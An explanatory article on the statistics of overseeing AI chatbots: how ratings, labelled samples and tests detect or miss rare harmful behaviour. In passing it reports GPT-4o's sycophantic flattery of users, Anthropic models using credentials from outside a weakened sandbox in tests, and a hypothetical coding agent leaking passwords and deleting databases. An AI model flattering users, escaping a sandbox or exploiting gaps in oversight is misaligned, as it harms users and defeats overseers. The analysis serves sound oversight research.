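# What aggregate ratings can reveal about rare harmful AI behaviour

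## Rare harmful behaviour and the feedback an overseer sees

The companies that run AI chatbots cannot read most of what their models write. They judge a model mainly by feedback from users pressing rating buttons, paid annotators comparing answers, and other AI models evaluating them, along with averages and percentages that summarise this feedback. Such feedback is good for measuring common qualities, such as whether people like the answers, but much worse for revealing harmful behaviour that occurs once in a thousand conversations, or once in a million. How much worse is largely a statistical question, and statisticians and learning theorists have exact answers to much of it.

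The *overseer* is the person or organisation that must judge a model's behaviour from feedback, usually the developer but sometimes an auditor or a regulator. The *prevalence* of a harmful behaviour, written p, is the share of a model's outputs or conversations that show it. We have to specify which, because a conversation with one bad answer out of ten counts as harmful even though most of its outputs are fine. The running example is a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations (p = 0.001). It could be dangerous medical advice or a flaw planted in a user's code, since much of the statistics depends only on the rate.

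### What one in a thousand amounts to

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. Suppose that each of them holds one conversation a week. The behaviour in the running example then occurs in

1,200,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,200,000 conversations a week,

or about two every second. A behaviour with a prevalence of one in a million would still turn up 1,200 times a week. One conversation per person is a cautious assumption, too. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, more than 700 million weekly users were sending OpenAI's chatbot about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, which comes to roughly 25 messages per user per week.

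How serious 1.2 million cases are depends on the harm. Brusque replies are tolerable at that rate, but working instructions for a poison are not. For the gravest harms even one case may be too many, so a developer who expects a million queries has to consider failures that occur only once in a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets used before release typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Test queries may also differ in kind from what real users ask, which is a separate problem, but the gap in numbers would remain even if the test set were perfectly representative. A tester who reads 1,000 conversations can expect to see the behaviour in the running example about once.

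### From a conversation to a percentage

After release, the overseer has far more conversations to draw on, but most are unrated because only a few users leave ratings. The company loses more information when it combines the ratings into a single figure, and again when it compares that figure with last month's or with the figure for another version of the model.

The overseer loses the most information at the start, because users rate very few conversations. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, over nine weeks and about 6,300 conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and those ratings fell in only 2% of the conversations. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, about six of the 6,300 conversations would be harmful. If users rated those as seldom as the rest, the chance that at least one of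 the six had a rating would be about one in eight. The overseer would need about 50,000 conversations to expect a single harmful conversation with a rating.

People also do not rate at random. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses ratings of Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, using 42,857 samples from each of October and November 2024. The share of thumbs-up was 75.7% in October and 73.4% in November. The paper warns that people who press the buttons are a self-selected group, and that rates among rated conversations should not be compared directly with rates in general traffic. It is hard to guess which way this selection distorts the ratings. Users angered by a reply may rate more often than others, which would help an overseer, but users misled without noticing have no reason to press either button.

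Pooling ratings also removes the link to individual cases. A figure such as 75.7% is an *aggregate rating*, which summarises many interactions, while an *item-level label* is a verdict on one particular output that somebody can look up and check. A thumbs-down can serve as either, depending on what the company keeps. Anthropic stores rated conversations, including the turns that led up to the rating, for longer than ordinary ones, so its staff can trace the percentage back to the cases, but an outsider who has only the percentage cannot.

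The main kinds of feedback differ in what a single observation is and in what the usual summary leaves open.

| Kind of feedback | A single observation | Usual summary | What the summary leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A click by a user who chose to rate | Share of thumbs-up | The experience of everyone who did not click |
| Score | A grade, for example from 1 to 5 | Mean score | Which outputs did worst, and how badly |
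| Pairwise comparison | A choice between two responses | Win rate | Whether the winning response was acceptable |
| Judge flag | A verdict from an AI model or classifier | Share of outputs flagged | How many flags are wrong, and how many cases have no flag |
| A/B test | The reactions of users who get one of two versions at random | Difference between the versions | Faults that both versions share |

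A pairwise comparison always has a winner, even when both responses are harmful, so a model can have an excellent win rate and still produce harmful responses. Random assignment makes the A/B test the best instrument in the table for attributing a change to a new version, but the test shows no difference when a behaviour occurs equally often in both versions, however common that behaviour is.

A *judge* is an AI model or classifier that labels another model's outputs. It can label conversations that no user rated, which gets around the shortage of ratings. Developers already run classifiers on this scale for other purposes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes usage patterns by using a classifier to sort messages from a 0.1% sample of users into 53 categories. A 0.1% sample of 1.2 billion weekly users would contain 1.2 million people. At one conversation each, it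 would include about 1,200 harmful conversations a week in the running example. The obstacle is therefore usually the judge's accuracy rather than the sample size.

Companies make decisions based on these summaries. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before a launch the company shows a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The A/B tests for this update looked good, but some expert testers who had talked with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company relied on the test results and launched the update, then started to withdraw it four days after the rollout began. The behaviour was hardly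 rare, so a larger sample of the same ratings would probably not have helped.

Developers also use ratings in training, often through a *reward model*, which learns from ratings or comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. Its predictions then guide the training of another model. The GPT-4o update had used thumbs data as an additional training signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They chose this reaction because it was plentiful, was correlated with users returning, and was easy to interpret as positive. They did not consider harm in making that choice, and a separate reward model covered safety. Their data coded a reply with a heart as 1 and a reply without one as 0, so it counted the absence of a reaction,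 by far the most common outcome, as negative feedback.

### Samples, tests and their errors

The Meta experiment also helps illustrate the statistics, because Love reactions are about as rare as the harm in the running example. Roughly 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Han and colleagues trained two versions of a model to attract more of them, one mildly and one strongly. They randomly assigned users to the old version or one of the new ones and recorded the reactions to a million prompts per version. At the reported rates, the old version drew about 1,000 Love reactions, the mildly trained version about 1,097 (9.7% more) and the strongly trained version about 1,280 (28% more).

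The 97 extra reactions could be due to chance, because a count of rare events varies from sample to sample by roughly its own square root. A count near 1,000 varies by about 32, and the difference between two such counts varies by about 46. This typical variation in the difference is its *standard error*, and the gap of 97 is 2.1 times as large. A *statistical test* calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide if the versions did not differ, which here is 3.4% of the time. This figure is called a p-value and is unrelated to the prevalence p. Researchers commonly accept a difference as real when the p-value is below 5%.

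Such a test can make two kinds of error. A *type I error*, or false alarm, is accepting a difference that does not exist, and the 5% threshold limits how often this happens. A *type II error*, or miss, is overlooking a difference that does exist. The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference, which is 1 minus the chance of a miss. Power grows with the size of the sample and the size of the difference, and it can be surprisingly low when rates are low. If the true lift of the mildly trained version were 9.7%, a repeat of the experiment with a million new prompts per version would pass the 5% threshold only about 56% of the time. With a lift of 28%, a miss would be very unlikely. Misses are the more dangerous error for an overseer looking for harm, because people tend to take a negative test as reassurance.

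All these figures assume *independent sampling*, meaning that every observation comes from the same population and the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. Han and colleagues treat each prompt as an independent trial, but they assigned users to the versions, and one enthusiastic user may leave hearts on dozens of replies. This clustering makes counts fluctuate more than the formula assumes. If it raised the variance (the square of the standard error) by just 17%, the smaller of the two results would no longer pass the 5% threshold, while the larger would still pass after an eightfold increase. Harmful conversations may well cluster too, since a few people who keep pushing a model towards bad behaviour can account for many of them. In that case, a thousand conversations from fifty users provide less information than a thousand from a thousand users.

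The Love experiment was easier than almost any search for harm in one respect: every click was recorded, so the researchers could count reactions without error. Harmful replies can be counted only after a person or a judge has labelled them, and labellers make mistakes. Their *sensitivity*, written s, is the share of harmful outputs that they flag, so a judge that flags 900 of every 1,000 harmful conversations has s = 0.9. Their *false positive rate*, written f, is the share of harmless outputs that they wrongly flag. It differs from the type I error, which concerns the conclusion from a whole sample rather than the verdict on a single output. Measuring s and f requires *ground-truth labels*, which are item-level labels that one accepts as correct, usually because experts have reviewed the cases carefully. Such labels are expensive, and measuring sensitivity also requires a stock of cases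 known to be harmful.

### Four things an overseer may want

"Knowing about" a rare harmful behaviour can mean several things, and feedback that is enough for one may be useless for another. We can distinguish four tasks, in rough order of difficulty.

An overseer's least demanding task is to detect that the behaviour exists. One confirmed case from any source is enough to show this, but finding no cases is much weaker evidence that the behaviour doesn't exist.

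Estimating the prevalence of a harmful behaviour requires a count, a sample drawn in a known way, and some knowledge of how often the labels are wrong. Screenshots from angry users can prove that a behaviour exists, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many conversations they were drawn from. The rate matters for decisions. At OpenAI's scale, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1.2 million harmful conversations a week, while 1 in 10,000 would mean 120,000.

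Finding the harmful conversations is harder than estimating how common they are. An overseer who knew the exact prevalence would still not know which 1.2 million of the week's 1.2 billion conversations were harmful. Without finding them, nobody can warn the people affected or work out what triggered the behaviour.

Training the behaviour away requires a signal that favours a harmless response over the harmful one in the situations where the harm arises. The overseer then needs to show that the training worked by estimating the rate again, which is harder once harmful responses are rarer. If training has cut the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a sample of the same size will contain, on average, a tenth as many harmful responses.

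Each task usually requires more observations, or more detailed ones, than the task before it, but the order is not strict. Red teams, testers who attack a model on purpose, can collect dozens of harmful cases without learning how common they are in ordinary use. Retraining for some other purpose may remove a behaviour that nobody had noticed.

An overseer needs to know which of the four tasks each kind of feedback allows, and what resources those tasks require. One requirement is *sample complexity*, the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. Sometimes no number is enough. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, and the prevalence of a harm may not be identifiable from ratings. If the people whom a model has misled never rate its responses, the overseer would learn no more about that harm from a billion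 thumbs ratings than from a thousand.

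## How many perfectly labelled outputs it takes to see a rare failure

Ratings may not determine the prevalence of a harm at all, so suppose the overseer instead has a random sample of outputs, each correctly labelled. Real labellers make errors, which generally increase the number of outputs needed, so this best case gives the minimum an overseer would have to collect.

If a share p of outputs is harmful, a single output is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent outputs are all harmless with probability

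(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a failure, an overseer who reads 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of finding no failures.

### The rule of three

How many clean outputs would justify the claim that the prevalence is below 1 in 1,000? By the usual convention, the overseer may make the claim if a model with exactly that prevalence would produce a clean sample no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

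n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For p = 0.001 the answer is 2,995 clean outputs (2,994 fall just short), and for one in a million it is about three million. The shortcut is known as the *rule of three*: after n outputs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the prevalence is about 3/n. AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts, can serve as an example. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses samples of this size throughout, and 520 clean outputs give an upper bound of 0.57%, nearly six times the rate in the running example.

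This kind of test often rejects models whose failure rate is below the limit. A model that fails once in 2,000 outputs, half the limit, would produce 2,995 clean outputs only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000. The overseer can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but the sample must then grow to about 4,740. The overseer must decide this before sampling, because one who keeps sampling until the results look good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

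### Why a better analysis does not help

No statistical method can reliably distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 outputs from one that never fails if it has only 1,000 labelled outputs from each. In 37% of such samples, the faulty model produces no failures, so its labels are identical to the perfect model's. A method that passes samples with no failures will therefore pass the faulty model 37% of the time, and changing the method to reject those samples would make it reject the perfect model every time. Only a larger sample makes it less likely that the faulty model will produce no failures. The sample size needed is a multiple of 1/p, where p is the failure rate, and the multiple depends on how much error the overseer will accept.

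Kaur reaches a similar limit for an overseer who wants to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. The *likelihood ratio* measures the evidence by dividing the probability of the result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower one. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. For 520 clean outputs the ratio is 0.77, so an overseer who had thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44%. It would take about 4,600 clean outputs to cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold. Kaur also shows that rescoring or aggregating the results cannot add evidence. A stricter definition of harm can make failures more frequent and so easier to find, but the overseer is then measuring the rate of something else.

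By the same calculation, 299 clean outputs are enough to meet the 5% standard for a harm with a prevalence of 1%, and AdvBench exceeds that number. Very rare harms are much harder to test for. If a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts, even an entirely clean result would less than halve the odds of any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 against a rate half as high.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested their methods on outputs that small language models produce between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. To measure the true frequencies, they drew about 4.3 billion random samples for each model and type of input. A one-in-a-billion output would appear only about four times in that many samples. The methods themselves had a budget of 65,536 samples. With that few, taking the fraction of samples that contain the output almost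 always gives zero, which, as Wu and Hilton point out, cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

All this applies only to the labels of independent outputs. Testers who steer the model towards failures, or who use the probabilities it computes internally, have more information and may need far fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some queries produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples, which shows why such methods are needed.

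### From seeing a failure to measuring its rate

An overseer who also wants to know how common the behaviour is needs a larger sample. Because a count of k failures varies by about √k, the relative error of the estimated rate k/n is about 1/√k. The accuracy therefore depends on how many failures the sample contains, and much less on how many outputs the overseer had to read to find them. To estimate p to within a relative error e, with 95% confidence, the overseer needs

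n ≈ 3.84/(p e²)

outputs, where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the number of standard errors that a 95% interval extends to each side.

| Task | Prevalence 1 in 1,000 | Prevalence 1 in 10,000 | Prevalence 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | 2,995 | 29,956 | 3.0 million |
| Estimate within 50% of the true rate | 15,400 | 154,000 | 15.4 million |
| Estimate within 10% of the true rate | 384,000 | 3.84 million | 384 million |

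In the running example, measuring the rate to within 10% takes about 128 times as many labels as detecting the behaviour, and the overseer would find about 384 harmful outputs in the process. Halving the error to 5% would quadruple the number of labels needed.

With few failures, the overseer also needs a different kind of interval. The textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, uses the *normal approximation*, which treats the count as if it followed a symmetrical bell curve. But a count that averages one or two is lopsided and cannot fall below zero. The formula also takes its standard error from the sample, so a sample with no failures has a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0, which would mean the behaviour never occurs. At a true prevalence of 1 in 1,000, 37% of samples of 1,000 outputs contain no failures, and the 95% interval contains the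 true rate only about 63% of the time.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Its upper end is the prevalence at which there is a 2.5% chance of a count at or below the observed one. Its lower end is the prevalence at which there is a 2.5% chance of a count at or above it. The interval contains the true prevalence at least 95% of the time, whatever that prevalence is.

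| Failures found | Clopper-Pearson 95% interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 | 0 to 0.37% | 0 to 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0025% to 0.56% | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 0.048% to 0.18% | 0.038% to 0.16% |
| 100 in 100,000 | 0.081% to 0.12% | 0.080% to 0.12% |

If a sample of 1,000 outputs contains no failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval has an upper limit of 0.37%, while the rule of three gives 0.30%. They differ because the Clopper-Pearson interval splits its 5% error between both ends, and the rule of three puts it all at the upper end. With one failure in 1,000 outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) examines these intervals for harmful outputs and finds that plain sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero because well-trained models so rarely produce harm.

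### What prior beliefs add

An overseer who already has good reasons to trust a model can use Bayesian statistics to take them into account. The overseer assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, called a *prior*, and updates it with the results. The sample size needed depends heavily on the prior. Suppose that the model either fails once in 1,000 outputs or never fails, and that the overseer wants the probability of the faulty version to be at most 5% after the test. If that probability starts at 10%, the overseer needs 747 outputs without a failure. The number rises to 2,943 if it starts at 50%, and to 5,140 if it starts at 90%.

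A more realistic prior covers every value of p. If the overseer considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, 2,994 clean outputs reduce the probability that p exceeds 0.001 to 5%, which is nearly the same result as the rule of three. A more optimistic prior has the same effect as additional clean outputs. If the overseer's prior is as favourable as if 2,994 clean outputs had already been observed, the overseer reaches the same confidence without running any test. That confidence is justified only if there are good grounds for the prior.

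Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how little a clean record means without such a basis. Under their version of complete prior ignorance, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing will survive a further time t with probability

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for time t₀ without failing therefore has only even odds of running for another t₀ without failing. Similarly, if the overseer considers all prevalences equally likely, then after 2,994 clean outputs the chance that the next 2,995 are also clean is one half. At OpenAI's 1.2 billion conversations a week, the chance of a week without a failure would be about 1 in 400,000. Littlewood and Strigini add that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe before the test begins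 that the system meets that target.

### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know which of two models fails less. This can be harder than detecting a failure in either model, because the overseer has to measure a small difference between two uncertain rates. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how new Anthropic models behaved in more than 1,800 test scenarios. The models worked inside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate them. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

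For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of runs needed for each model is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% threshold with the 80% power. With rates of 3.1% and 3.3% this comes to about 120,000 runs of each model. If each model ran 1,800 scenarios once, the gap amounts to about four scenarios, and a test of that size would detect a true difference of 0.2 percentage points only about 6% of the time. The two figures are no basis for ranking the models. The same test is quite large enough for bigger gaps: Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a rate of 5.1%, about three standard errors above Mythos 5.2, and the earlier Mythos 5 had a rate of 39%.

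Running both models on the same scenarios can reduce the number of outputs needed, because only the scenarios where they behave differently affect the comparison. If both failed in the same 2.5% of scenarios, about 27,000 shared scenarios would be enough to tell a 3.1% failure rate from a 3.3% one. Confirming a large improvement takes fewer outputs. For example, checking that retraining has cut a failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 11,000 outputs from each version.

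### Many behaviours, and outputs that resemble each other

An overseer is seldom looking for just one behaviour. Suppose that there are 100 of them, each with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. A sample of 2,995 outputs misses any particular one with probability 5%, so on average it misses five of the 100. To have a 95% chance of catching them all, it is enough to reduce the chance of missing each one to 0.05/100, which takes

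ln(0.0005)/ln(0.999) ≈ 7,600

outputs. The number grows slowly, and 1,000 behaviours would need only about 9,900. An overseer who finds no failure of any kind can stay with 2,995, since a bound on the combined rate is also a bound on each part of it. The larger sample matters when some of the behaviours have turned up and the overseer wants to clear the rest. In either case somebody must check every output for every behaviour.

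These calculations all require independent outputs, drawn under the conditions of actual use. Conversations clustered by user are not independent. If the overseer draws m conversations from each user, and the correlation between conversations with the same user is ρ, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the *design effect*. With 20 conversations from each of 150 users and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 3,000 conversations then provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a sample with no failures rises from roughly 0.1% to 0.3%.

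A large sample can still miss a rare failure if it comes from too few users. If one user in 1,000 triggers the behaviour in every conversation and no other user ever does, the prevalence is about 1 in 1,000 conversations. But a sample from 150 users has an 86% chance of including none of the users who trigger it, however many conversations the sample contains. Drawing one conversation from each of 3,000 users would cut that chance to about 5%.

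### Failures that nobody has listed

So far the overseer has known what to look for, but a new model may also fail in ways that nobody has thought of. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the chance that the next output will contain a new kind of failure. It is the share of outputs whose kind of failure has occurred exactly once. Suppose a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software by itself, has produced 10,000 outputs. Reviewers find 12 leaked passwords, seven deleted databases and ten other failures, each of a kind seen only once. The estimate is then 10/10,000, or about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

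This works because we can leave out each output in turn and check whether its failure would be new to someone who had seen only the others. It would be new exactly when none of the others shows that kind of failure. The share of outputs with one-off failures therefore equals, on average, the chance that the next output after n − 1 others shows a new kind of failure.

The general guarantee for the estimate is too weak for rare failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a result by McAllester and Ortiz, according to which, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

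1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the truth for a sample of size N. At 95% confidence and N = 3,000, that is an error of up to nine percentage points. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 points, the sample would have to contain about 26 million outputs. This is a worst-case figure that makes no use of the fact that failures are rare, so bounds designed for failures can do better.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed such a bound, which also allows the tester to stop at any time. They imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the probability of a new kind of failure is still at least u. Each output without a new failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λu, where λ is the size of the bet, and each new failure reduces the money. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the chance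 that the gambler ever turns one dollar into twenty is at most 5%. If the gambler does reach twenty dollars, the tester can reject the claim, however many times they have checked before. The procedure averages over many bet sizes and starting points because the probability of a new failure falls as testing continues.

On SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, this bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound with a simple correction for repeated looks, and even tighter than one that is valid for only one look. Li and colleagues point out that no useful bound can be fixed before the data come in, because a model might have so many different failures, each so rare, that almost all of them remain unseen after any chosen number of tests. Reviewers must also agree on when two failures count as the same kind, which is largely a matter of judgement.

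*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes a related measure that also counts conditions that appear in the data fewer times than a chosen minimum. This may suit an overseer better, because having seen a situation once gives little reason to trust a model in it.

### The 1993 case against certification by testing

Engineers faced this arithmetic long before chatbots, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants, where the required failure rates are far lower. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not establish such rates. Their example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

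Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered two ways around this. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend had continued, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where a 3.65-fold increase in the mean time to failure took nearly 12 times as much testing. Returns diminish because testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining bugs cause failures too rarely to be found quickly.

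The alternative was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a trillion. But testers cannot confirm independence at such rates without observing joint failures, which brings back the original problem. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

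Slow systems that testers can run quickly are an exception. According to Butler and Finelli, a system that receives one input a day but takes only a tenth of a second to test would need about 1.3 years of testing. They thought this exception was of little use for flight control, but chatbots may be closer to it because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. They think the doubt then moves to the test equipment and the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether each result is correct, which for a chatbot is the labeller. To show with 95% confidence that a service with 1.2 billion conversations a week averages less than one failure a week, an overseer would need three weeks of complete traffic, or 3.6 billion conversations, all failure-free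 and correctly labelled.

Some engineers concluded from the 1993 papers that probabilities are the wrong tool for design faults, while others used the argument to defend certification without proof of reliability. Many readers thought Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit on what testing could demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had set no such number, and that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini would rather have society openly accept a less stringent requirement, at least early in a system's life, than have engineers claim more than their evidence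 can support.

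## What average ratings reveal about a rare failure

An overseer who has only an average rating needs far more data to detect a rare failure than one with perfect labels. Ratings vary for many reasons unrelated to harm, such as a user's mood or a dull answer, and the effect of the few ratings that follow a failure is hard to distinguish from this variation.

Suppose that a failure lowers a conversation's rating by D points on average, and that ratings have a standard deviation of σ. If a share p of conversations fail, the mean falls by pD. The mean of n ratings also varies by chance, with a standard error of σ/√n. To detect the fall with 80% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% level (one that looks only for a fall), the overseer needs pD to be about 2.49 standard errors, which gives

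n ≈ 6.18 σ²/(pD)².

In the running example, suppose ratings range from one to five stars, with σ = 1 and D = 2. The mean then falls by 0.002 points, and the overseer needs about 1.5 million ratings to detect this drop. About 1,550 of those ratings come from harmful conversations, and together they lower the total by about 3,100 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1,240.

Because p is squared, a failure that is ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many ratings. By the rule of three, it would require only ten times as many if the labels were perfect.

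The overseer needs fewer ratings if it counts one-star ratings instead of averaging all ratings. Suppose that 2% of harmless conversations and 80% of harmful ones get one star. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the share of one-star ratings rises from 2% to 2.078%, and the same test requires about 199,000 ratings. That is a little over an eighth of the number needed when using the mean, but the number still grows with 1/p², where p is the prevalence.

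| Feedback | Prevalence 1 in 1,000 | Prevalence 1 in 10,000 | Prevalence 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 1.5 million | 155 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Share of one-star ratings | 199,000 | 19.9 million | 199 billion |
| Perfect item-level labels | 2,995 | 29,956 | 3.0 million |

The last row uses the stricter standard of a 95% chance of seeing a failure. At 80%, the running example would need 1,609 labels. At a prevalence of one in a million, a test of the mean would take about 25 years even if all of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users rated one conversation every week.

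### An unstable baseline and missing ratings

These figures assume that the overseer knows exactly what the mean would be without the failure. An overseer who has to estimate it from an earlier version of the model needs about 3.1 million ratings of each version. The baseline must also be stable to within 0.002 points. If one group of users rates half a point higher on average than another, a shift of 0.4% of the traffic from one group to the other moves the mean by 0.002 points.

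A failure in one rated conversation out of 1,000 can change the thumbs-up share by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if it turns every affected thumbs-up into a thumbs-down. The thumbs-up share for Claude in *Who's in Charge?* moved far more than that, falling by 2.3 points in a month. An A/B test would cancel out this drift, but it would also cancel out the effect of any failure that both versions share.

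Collecting more ratings does not remove uncertainty about the baseline. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) handles the general problem, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, by replacing each hypothesis with a set of possible distributions. A test then has to work even for the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. If the harmless mean might drift down by 0.001 points on its own, the smallest gap between the two cases is 0.001 points instead of 0.002, and the overseer needs 6.2 million ratings. If it might drift down by 0.002 points, a harmless model and a faulty one can have the same mean, and the overseer cannot tell them apart with any number of ratings.

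If only 1% of conversations receive a rating, 1.5 million ratings require about 155 million conversations. OpenAI would have that many within a day, but a service with a million conversations a month would need almost 13 years. The number required also depends on which conversations users rate. If they rate harmful conversations half as often as others, the prevalence of harm among rated conversations halves, and the overseer needs about 620 million conversations. If they rate harmful conversations five times as often as others, about six million are enough.

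Participation varies widely between services. In the public chatbot described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of users gave some thumbs feedback, and 19% of conversations contained at least one rating. Developers can also look for dissatisfaction in users' follow-up messages. *Reading Between the Lines* classified the sentiment of these messages for the coding assistant Cider Chat, which covered about 67% of conversations, compared with the 2% that had thumbs ratings. This method helps only with failures that users notice and complain about.

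### Le Cam's two-point method

The statistician Lucien Le Cam devised a method that shows how much any statistic could achieve, including ones cleverer than the mean or the one-star share. Here it compares a case in which the model never fails with one in which it fails with prevalence p. If the two cases produce samples with almost the same probabilities, any test that rarely raises a false alarm in the first case will usually miss the failure in the second.

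The *total variation distance* between the two worlds is the largest difference, over all sets of samples, between a set's probabilities in the two worlds. For every test, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss is at least 1 minus this distance.

Total variation is awkward to calculate for a large sample, so statisticians often bound it with the *chi-squared divergence*. Write Q(x) for the share of harmless conversations that get rating x, and G(x) for the share of harmful ones. The divergence between them is

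χ² = Σ (G(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x),

summed over all the ratings. Dividing by Q(x) gives more weight to ratings that are rare among harmless conversations, since a few extra cases stand out more there.

The overseer never sees G on its own. In the faulty world, the share of conversations with rating x is (1 − p)Q(x) + pG(x), which differs from Q(x) by p(G(x) − Q(x)). Every difference shrinks by a factor of p, so the divergence, which squares the differences, shrinks by p². For n independent ratings the divergence is

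(1 + p²χ²)ⁿ − 1,

which stays small as long as n is well below 1/(p²χ²). Total variation is at most half the square root of this quantity, so it stays small too. Any test therefore needs a number of ratings on the order of 1/(p²χ²).

The following distributions fit the running example. The harmless mean is 3.58 stars, with a standard deviation very close to 1, and the harmful mean is 1.58 stars.

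| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations | 2% | 12% | 31% | 36% | 19% |
| Harmful conversations | 80% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 5% |

Here χ² is about 31. By Le Cam's bound, any test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power needs at least about 38,000 ratings. The bound is somewhat loose, and the practical figure is closer to the 199,000 calculated above.

The chi-squared divergence also explains why the one-star share needs far fewer ratings than the mean. An overseer may replace the numbers one to five with any other scores and average those instead. The number of ratings needed is always 6.18/p² divided by D²/σ² for the new scores, and the maximum of D²/σ² is χ². The usual star values give a D²/σ² of about 4. Scoring one star as 1 and everything else as 0 gives 31.04, and the best possible scores give 31.05, which would save only about 40 ratings out of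 199,000.

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) prove a more general result of this kind in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*. Reducing each observation to one of a few categories raises the number of samples needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that the categories suit the two distributions being compared. Having few rating categories therefore matters less than having badly chosen ones. But an overseer has to know roughly how users rate the harmful conversations to choose the categories well.

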